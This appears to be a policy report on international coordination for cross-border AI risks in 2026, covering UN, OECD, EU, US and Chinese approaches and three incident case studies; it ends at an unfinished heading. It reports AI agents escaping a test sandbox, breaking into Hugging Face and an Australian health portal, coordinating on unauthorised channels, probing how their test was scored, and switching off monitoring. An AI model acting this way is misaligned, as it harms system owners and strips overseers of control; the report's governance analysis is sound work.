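# International coordination on cross-border AI risks: what institutions can realistically do in 2026

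## What makes an AI risk cross-border, and what can international bodies do about one?

A cross-border AI risk is a risk of harm in one country from an AI system built, run or misused in another. It arises largely because a few countries build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, while people almost everywhere use it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). Yet over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026).

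*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements at the United Nations General Assembly's debate of world leaders in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. That month, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). International bodies can do anything from holding a meeting to inspecting a laboratory, but most of what exists today is closer to holding meetings.

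### How harm crosses a border

AI risks most commonly cross borders when a company runs a model in one country and offers it over the internet to people in another. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN panel's first report documents links between severe mental health harm and chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. A person in Nairobi who suffers that kind of harm may be using a chatbot whose developer, servers and records are in California. Deliberate misuse can cross borders in the same way, with the offender, the server and the victim in three different countries.

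AI agents can also reach foreign computers without anyone intending it. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and running code, with little human direction. On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's research team used an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. When an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, the agent got round the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the UN panel found that a local failure could spread across national boundaries, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

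An open model's weights are files containing the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 policy dialogue said several firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. If such a firm downloads an open model and the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one, so a user who wants the flaw can keep using the old version.

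Competition spreads risk across borders even when no system or file crosses one. If a developer spends three extra months testing a model and a foreign rival skips the tests and takes its customers, the careful developer has a reason to test less next time, and its government has a reason not to require the tests. Camelli and de Mooij warn that concentrating computing power, data and technical skill in a few firms and jurisdictions may lead to a race to the bottom. The European Union's delegation gave a similar warning at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Direct evidence is hard to get because companies rarely disclose that they dropped a test to keep up with a rival.

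### Why one country's rules do not suffice

The country that suffers the harm often has no authority over the developer and no access to its records. Australia faced both problems after the June breach. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks later, when it emailed a public mailbox. Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion, so they depended on OpenAI for an account of it. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing in late September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

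Australia plans to create a national AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Such a regulator can set conditions for companies that want to sell in Australia, but it would normally need help from American authorities to seize logs or question staff in San Francisco. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 paper, lists the lack of standard procedures for such cooperation among the main cross-border gaps and cites the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a precedent. Countries in that treaty help one another investigate computer crime and collect electronic evidence. But the treaty's offences require intent, so it is better suited to pursuing a fraudster than to investigating an AI agent that broke into a system without being told to.

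A jurisdiction with a large market has more leverage. The EU can require foreign developers to follow its rules as a condition of selling to European customers, and many will comply rather than leave. But the model that entered the Australian portal was internal, and a rule that applies only to products on sale may not cover it. Market access is also weak leverage against someone who runs a downloaded copy at home, and a small country may get little leverage from its market.

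National reporting laws leave a further gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, finds that eight of the twenty have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Where a duty exists, each company or public body has to report only on what it controls. No law in the study requires anyone to combine reports across providers, so regulators in three countries could each receive one report of the same failure without knowing that it was part of a pattern.

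### Five tools, from weakest to strongest

International bodies have roughly five tools for closing these gaps. The stronger ones generally require more consent from states, more money and more time.

Convening means bringing governments together, often with companies and scientists, to discuss a problem. States need only agree to attend, and the host usually pays. It can start within weeks when a government already holds the chair. France, for example, used its month in the Security Council's rotating presidency to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. Meetings open to all states take longer to organize. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance launched in September 2025 and held its first session in July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Dialogue received no new money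 from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff, as Camelli and de Mooij explain. Its format also rules out negotiation, which makes it easier for states to agree to attend but limits what a session can produce.

Shared scientific assessment gives governments a common account of the evidence. They must agree to set up a panel and to nominate or appoint its members, but they do not have to accept its conclusions. A panel needs modest resources, mostly a secretariat and experts' time. A first report can appear within a year. The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025, and the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Scientists can also do this work outside the UN. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but its independent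 experts kept full discretion over the content. But an assessment cannot supply evidence that nobody has collected. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), written by three researchers and published by the OECD, notes that historical evidence is limited and that a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use. Governments may therefore have to act before they know the probabilities.

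Information sharing and incident reporting deal with particular events. An AI incident, in the plain sense, is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to actual harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Legal definitions differ. Incident reporting means telling a designated body about such events under set rules, usually so that others can learn from them. Notification is a fast warning from one government to another, or to an international body, about a serious incident. The consent and the speed depend on the version:

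- A monitor that draws on public sources needs no one's permission. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, already runs one.
- Voluntary reports need willing companies, and a form and a staff to receive them. An organisation with both can start within months.
- Compulsory reports need a national law in each country where the developers are, plus permission for the regulator to pass the contents abroad. That usually takes years.

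Funding matters more for this system than for a meeting, because the system needs permanent staff to check what arrives and protect secrets. A warning between two governments can be cheaper. It needs named contacts, a secure line and an agreement on when to use it.

Common standards set out a single way to do something everywhere, such as measuring a dangerous capability or grading the severity of an incident. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes an international system of risk categories modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events. Technical experts must reach consensus on the text, and regulators or customers must then adopt it, since most standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Companies and national standards bodies bear much of the cost by lending their specialists. The work is slow. The European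 Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 for standards to support its AI law, and participants in the July 2026 dialogue counted approval of the first one among that summer's successes.

Binding obligations with verification are the strongest tool. States accept legal duties, and someone checks that states or companies comply. Each state normally has to sign and ratify a treaty before it applies there, and must then admit inspectors or accept some technical substitute. Verification needs a standing budget and methods that reveal enough to be useful without exposing trade or military secrets. Negotiation and ratification usually take years. The Security Council can impose duties on all UN members much faster, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto its decisions.

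### Which bodies hold which tools

The first four tools mostly produce soft law, meaning principles, declarations and standards that states endorse without a legal duty to follow them. Binding law creates that duty for the states that accept it. Soft law is quicker to agree on and easier to revise, but a government can ignore it with few consequences. A soft standard can still become binding within a country if the national parliament writes it into law.

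The number of states involved also matters. Multilateral action is open to many or all states, as at the UN. A coalition is a smaller group that acts without waiting for the rest, and bilateral action involves two governments. The Center on International Cooperation says the UN's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. The OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries outside existing international initiatives on AI governance.

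Rival powers can also lead their own coalitions. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories focused on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed. Tanner and colleagues report that some experts worry the two groups together will deepen a two-bloc view of AI governance.

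| Body | Members | Legal force | Main AI function |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 193 states | Assembly resolutions on AI are soft law; Security Council decisions can bind | Global Dialogue and scientific panel |
| OECD | Mostly high-income countries | Soft law | AI Principles, incident monitor, company reporting framework |
| G7 | Seven large advanced economies, with the EU | Soft law | Hiroshima AI Process for developers of advanced AI |
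| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Soft law | Leaders' declarations and shared principles |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join its AI treaty | Binding on states that ratify | Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Network of AI institutes | Public bodies from nine countries and the EU at its 2024 launch | None | Joint work on testing methods |
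| Coalitions | Pax Silica: 24 signatories; WAICO: 29 | Pax Silica: non-binding declaration; WAICO: founding agreement | Supply chains; development and cooperation |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Political deal | Exchange about AI incidents |

### What counts as realistic

In this report, a step is realistic if an international body can take it under its existing mandate, or if the states that must consent have already signalled their consent through a signed text, a vote or an official government statement. Appeals from people who cannot commit a state do not count, however prominent those people are. For example, at the Security Council in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for rapid systems to report and classify AI incidents, and Bengio called for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.

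The states that need to take part vary by tool. A scientific report can go ahead with a few dozen willing governments, but a scheme to verify what frontier developers do would miss most of the activity it is meant to check without the United States and China, because most of the computing power is there.

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two months earlier the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Unless that position changes, a framework with independent oversight of American developers fails the test. The second session of the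 Global Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, passes because the General Assembly has already authorised it, though a session can pass this test without making anyone safer. The scientific panel has a three-year remit and the Dialogue is authorised for only that one further session, so both will need fresh consent to continue beyond those limits.

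## What happened when AI incidents crossed borders in 2026?

Three episodes in 2026 tested how governments learn about AI harm that begins in another country. In two of them, OpenAI's agents entered external computer systems without being told to. In the third, people used AI agents to attack on purpose.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It meant to keep the test agents in an isolated environment, but some reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were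 mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test.

Both companies are American, but Hugging Face has users worldwide. The agents used some of those users' login credentials and downloaded private data, including four of Hugging Face's code repositories and a 731-megabyte dataset, according to OpenAI's August *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Neither company's July statement lists the account holders' countries of residence, so a foreign government could not tell from those statements whether its citizens were among the victims.

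Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin and said that the company had told law enforcement, without naming the agencies. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, and staff following it up found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared notes on 20 July and concluded that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

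OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. Responders found the message board after an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

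Some official bodies learned about the attack from the news. The OECD classed it as an incident in its public incident monitor, in an entry titled *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, before OpenAI's announcement. A day later, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, passed on Hugging Face's disclosure in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026).

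US and EU officials had more direct information. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). According to Foo (2026), European Commission officials said on 31 July that they had been briefed by OpenAI and by Anthropic, which had revealed the day before that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. An unsigned online article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that the companies got in touch before the incidents became public, but this is thin evidence for the order of events. OpenAI's own account of its initial response describes contact with Hugging Face, a software supplier and outside advisers but mentions no government. It therefore does not show when the White House and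 the Commission first heard, or whether any other government received a private warning.

Most of the follow-up took place in the United States. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, CyberScoop reported. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in a San Francisco court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this is a public nuisance under state law and asks the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He described the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for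 a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

If California wins, the court's order could change how OpenAI tests models, and people in other countries would benefit. But no foreign government is a party to the case, and a ruling could take years.

### The Australian health statistics portal

Australia waited much longer for a warning. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent accessed the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried gives the access date as 18 July, but other reports, including Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), agree on June. Even if the July date is right, the email came more than seven weeks after the access.

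OpenAI said it notified Australian officials after discovering the activity, according to Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*. It does not appear to have published the date of discovery, which is needed to judge the delay. In a 28 July update to its statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing "broader activity" by its models and would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. If the review had found the Australian access by then, OpenAI waited six weeks to tell Australia. If OpenAI found it only in September, it warned Australia fairly quickly, but its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system for almost three months.

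The email told officials that an agent had got behind the public part of the portal, and OpenAI also shared the weakness the agent had found. Officials held their technical briefing with the company on 22 September. Albanese spoke to Sam Altman the next day in New York, where both were attending UN meetings, and then told the press, thirteen days after the email. In the remarks ABC News reported, ministers did not mention warning other governments during that time, although other countries run similar portals and OpenAI's agents could have visited those too.

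The damage was small. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. The government still had to close the portal and move its data. Marles said this was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's computers. A reporting scheme limited to grave harm would probably not have covered the incident, even though it gave other governments good reason to check their own systems.

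Australia set up an inquiry to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why the country's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion.

### The autumn rise in attacks by people using AI agents

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

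Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

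These public warnings came at least about two months after the activity began. Cybersecurity agencies in allied countries often share such information privately, so some governments may have learned of the activity earlier. Governments outside those alliances may have had to wait for the public warnings.

The three warnings do not provide enough information to count AI incidents. The Japanese figure covers every reported breach by unauthorised access. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure does not separate them from the rest. Some reports may also concern break-ins from earlier months. The British centre described a trend, and the FBI described campaigns, each of which could include one victim or hundreds.

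The main difficulty is that a victim sees what an intruder did but usually not what software the intruder used. If someone uses a stolen password to take patient records from a hospital in Osaka, the hospital can report the theft without ever learning whether a person or an AI agent entered the password. Even if investigators later find that AI was involved, they still have to decide how much it contributed. An attack run entirely by an agent clearly meets the plain definition of an AI incident, but a fraudulent email in which a chatbot only corrected the spelling is a doubtful case.

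Attribution is harder still, because it means identifying the model, the person who used it and the country where that person was. Hugging Face had unusually good evidence in July. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model with none. If the attacker runs an open model on a private machine, the developer has no record of the attack. If the attacker buys resold access to a commercial model, the developer has records, but they may lead only to the person who opened the account. The attacker can also route the traffic through rented servers in a third country.

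A reporting system that relies on AI developers would therefore miss many of these attacks. Cybersecurity and privacy agencies receive reports from victims, but they would need to add a question about AI to their forms, and victims often wouldn't know the answer.

### Gaps in detection, warning, contact and evidence

Companies and agencies cannot warn a foreign government about an intrusion they haven't noticed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended, and Australia's agencies never detected the June intrusion themselves. OpenAI has since promised a system that alerts staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the work if a problem stays unresolved, according to CyberScoop. But in October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone's report on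 Bonta's lawsuit. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have helped before the intrusions were noticed, unless the law also required adequate monitoring.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

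EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Another OpenAI case tested that rule in the spring, when the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the requirement. OpenAI says the technology industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, PYMNTS reported. Companies report to Californian authorities under California's rules and to the Commission under the EU's, so neither set of rules would have guaranteed a warning to the Australian government.

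When OpenAI's staff suspected a link to Hugging Face, the two security teams spoke directly and settled the question the same day. OpenAI contacted the Australian government through a generic address, and the technical briefing came twelve days later. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to the address, but a named office with staff on call would remove that possible cause. Finding the right office is not simple, because an AI incident may belong to a cybersecurity agency, a privacy regulator, a health department or an AI institute, depending on the country. A company whose agents had entered systems in ten countries at once would have to find the right office in each. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world.

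Even the best outside investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report noted it. METR also knew that its findings might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and acknowledged that this influenced some of its judgments about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

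According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that a thorough investigation needs more than this, including staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent OpenAI questions on 10 August. In a follow-up letter after the August reports, his office said that key questions remained unanswered. The UN's scientific panel cannot compel a company to hand over its logs. California may be able to obtain internal records through its lawsuit, but other governments would see only what the court made public or what OpenAI agreed to give them.

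## Why do national approaches differ, and what does that block?

Governments could close some of these gaps by agreeing to warn one another and share evidence. They have agreed to little of this so far, partly because they want different things from AI and disagree about who should have authority over the companies that build it.

### The United States

The Trump administration wants American companies to lead in AI and other countries to use their products, and it sees international rules as a threat to that lead. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

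The next day, Kratsios warned the Security Council against a "drift toward global governance" and said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure. He also said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He had made a similar case in February, complaining in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

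The administration wants other countries to adopt common standards, provided the standards are American. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to a 2025 executive order on AI exports that aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. The administration is also open to some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also said that talks with allies continued on coordinating responses to certain security threats.

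At home, the federal government relies on voluntary measures. Trump began his second term by revoking an order that had required developers to give the government their safety test results. The news site Domino Theory reports that the administration became more open to safeguards after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a model that can exploit software flaws. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order giving the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out any licence or permit.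 Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note that it does not specify how officials should use the 30 days, beyond deciding whether the model is covered.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a second voluntary measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that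 the companies also agreed to work to prevent their tools from entering technical systems "in unintended ways". That wording would cover an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal, but neither article mentions a duty to warn the victim or a foreign government.

Binding American rules for frontier AI developers come mainly from states, including California and New York, and the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Domino Theory reports that a federal order in late 2025 sought to stop state laws from contradicting a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to the law firm Pillsbury, by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, and a bipartisan draft bill proposed temporarily overriding some state AI laws. If Congress overrode California's frontier model law, a foreign regulator could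 lose any arrangement that relied on it.

### China

China's government describes AI as the common property of humanity and accuses unnamed powers of trying to keep it for themselves. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and argued that they endanger global security by splitting technical standards and making systems incompatible. *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and developing countries to have more say in it. He also asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks.

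This position suits China's diplomats and also its companies, several of which publish open models. If every country may choose freely, it is harder for the United States to press its partners to avoid Chinese products.

Unlike the United States, China has binding national rules that apply before a product reaches the public. Domino Theory describes them as a patchwork that several agencies administer. Rules from 2021 require recommendation algorithms to promote "Core Socialist Values". Deepfake rules from 2022 require services to identify their users, label synthetic content and dispel rumours. Since 2023, generative AI providers have been responsible for what their services produce and have had to submit models to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for content security tests before release. The rules protect children and elderly people from manipulation and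 fraud, and also restrict political speech that the government does not want.

China is also building an international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a Pacific summit later that year. The first 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. In September, Fu told the Security Council that the organisation had come into being in Shanghai, called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join. A month earlier, Tanner and colleagues had still called it "proposed" and its Shanghai headquarters tentative. States usually have to ratify such an agreement after signing it, so the signatures are evidence of political support but not yet of a working institution. China says the body will support the UN's role, but it could also compete with the UN for the attention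 of developing countries with few diplomats to spare.

### The European Union

The EU treats AI largely as a matter of product safety and fundamental rights, and it regulates by law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. It requires testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. The act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so European officials can demand documents from a developer in San Francisco without going through the US government.

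In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to Tanner and colleagues. The transparency rules still took effect on 2 August. The delay matters more to a company selling recruitment software than to a frontier developer, whose duties come from the separate rules on general-purpose models.

At the Geneva dialogue in July, the EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline for AI policy. France went further in September, when its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council that the international community must regulate AI as it once regulated the atom. But Europe also cooperates with Washington. In June the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains.

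### Developing countries

Many developing countries worry less about AI moving too fast than about being left out. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computers, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking combines rich and poor governments, but it fits what developing countries said in New York in September. Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A country with no frontier developer has reason to fear that a pause would preserve the lead of the countries that have one.

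These governments also want a say in the rules. The UN's scientific panel distinguishes between having access to AI and being able to influence how companies develop it. Ghana's health ministry, for example, could buy an American diagnostic model without the staff or legal power to examine it. The panel warned that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026).

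Proposals for UN action differ. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, wanted the Security Council to act before a disaster, and said that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He also warned against over-regulation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. Developing countries have enough votes to put such proposals on the General Assembly's agenda, but the Assembly cannot make an American or Chinese company open its records.

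### How the differences get in the way

Different legal bases make it hard to share reports. EU law requires developers to send incident reports to the European Commission, and the AI Act allows the Commission to pass confidential information to foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. But no US federal agency can demand reports from all frontier developers, so the Commission would receive little in return. US agencies depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them, and companies may tell them less if they expect the information to reach the Commission, which can fine them. China's internet regulator can demand information, but its tests mainly concern content. A finding that a chatbot gave a forbidden political answer does little to help a Spanish hospital learn whether an agent can break into its network.

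Secrecy prevents governments from sharing tests. The American benchmark is classified because publishing its thresholds could reveal what the United States knows about attacking and defending computer systems, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. In June, officials had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing advanced models, to pause publication of its evaluation reports. Other governments, such as Indonesia's,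 might therefore never learn that a model scoring just below the secret threshold had been tested.

A government can keep an AI test secret and still share a safeguard that comes out of it. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment. It then worked with the company on a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, is passing the method to other developers. But the method goes to companies that belong to the group, and foreign governments still have to take the test result on trust.

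Export controls also reduce trust. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Kratsios has said that the highest-end chips "need to continue to be export-controlled", according to Kharon, a company that researches trade risks. A Chinese developer that reported an accident in detail might have to reveal which chips it was using and how many. American officials could use that information to tighten the controls, which gives the developer a reason not to report the accident. The United States also accuses Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's better model. American companies may therefore worry that sharing detailed test transcripts would help Chinese firms do this.

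The controls can also unsettle friendly countries. In mid-2026 American officials used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because they feared foreign adversaries would bypass its safeguards. Asia Society suggests this may have pushed companies and governments abroad to consider Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off. A government that doubts it will keep access to American AI has less reason to build its safety arrangements around American agencies. Still, export controls do not rule out every agreement, since Washington and Beijing have made a narrow deal on AI incidents while the dispute over chips continues.

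Even governments that want to cooperate may not know which officials to contact. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where officials who understand the models often lack power and those in charge often have no staff who can test a model. CAISI has the most expertise in the US government, but it cannot stop a release, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. It has also had trouble keeping a director; in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the White House cyber office also claim a role. In China, responsibility is spread across the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army, and none of them has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

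Asia Society argues that two leaders can approve cooperation and still see it fail because nobody has the job of carrying it out, though it does not claim that better organisation would settle the rivalry. The argument is persuasive for technical work such as joint tests, which need the same experts to meet repeatedly. It is weaker for an emergency warning, since a president can name one official to take the call.

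### Whose consent matters

According to the UN panel, the United States and China together hold about 90% of the leading AI computing power. Companies based in those two countries also build most frontier models. If every other country agreed to inspect its large data centres, the inspections would cover about a tenth of the total. Adding China would raise that share to roughly a quarter, while adding the United States instead would raise it to about 85%, so American consent matters most for any plan to check how developers train frontier models.

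The figure is a poor guide to other kinds of cooperation. It covers only the largest supercomputers, but a criminal can run a downloaded model on a few rented machines in almost any country. Police tracing that person may need help from a small state that hosts the server but has no supercomputer. Countries that make essential equipment also have more influence than their computing power suggests. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips. The EU's leverage comes from its market. Other countries can therefore improve warnings, investigations and product rules without both superpowers taking part, but they need both to verify frontier development.

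### Is it useful to have different rules?

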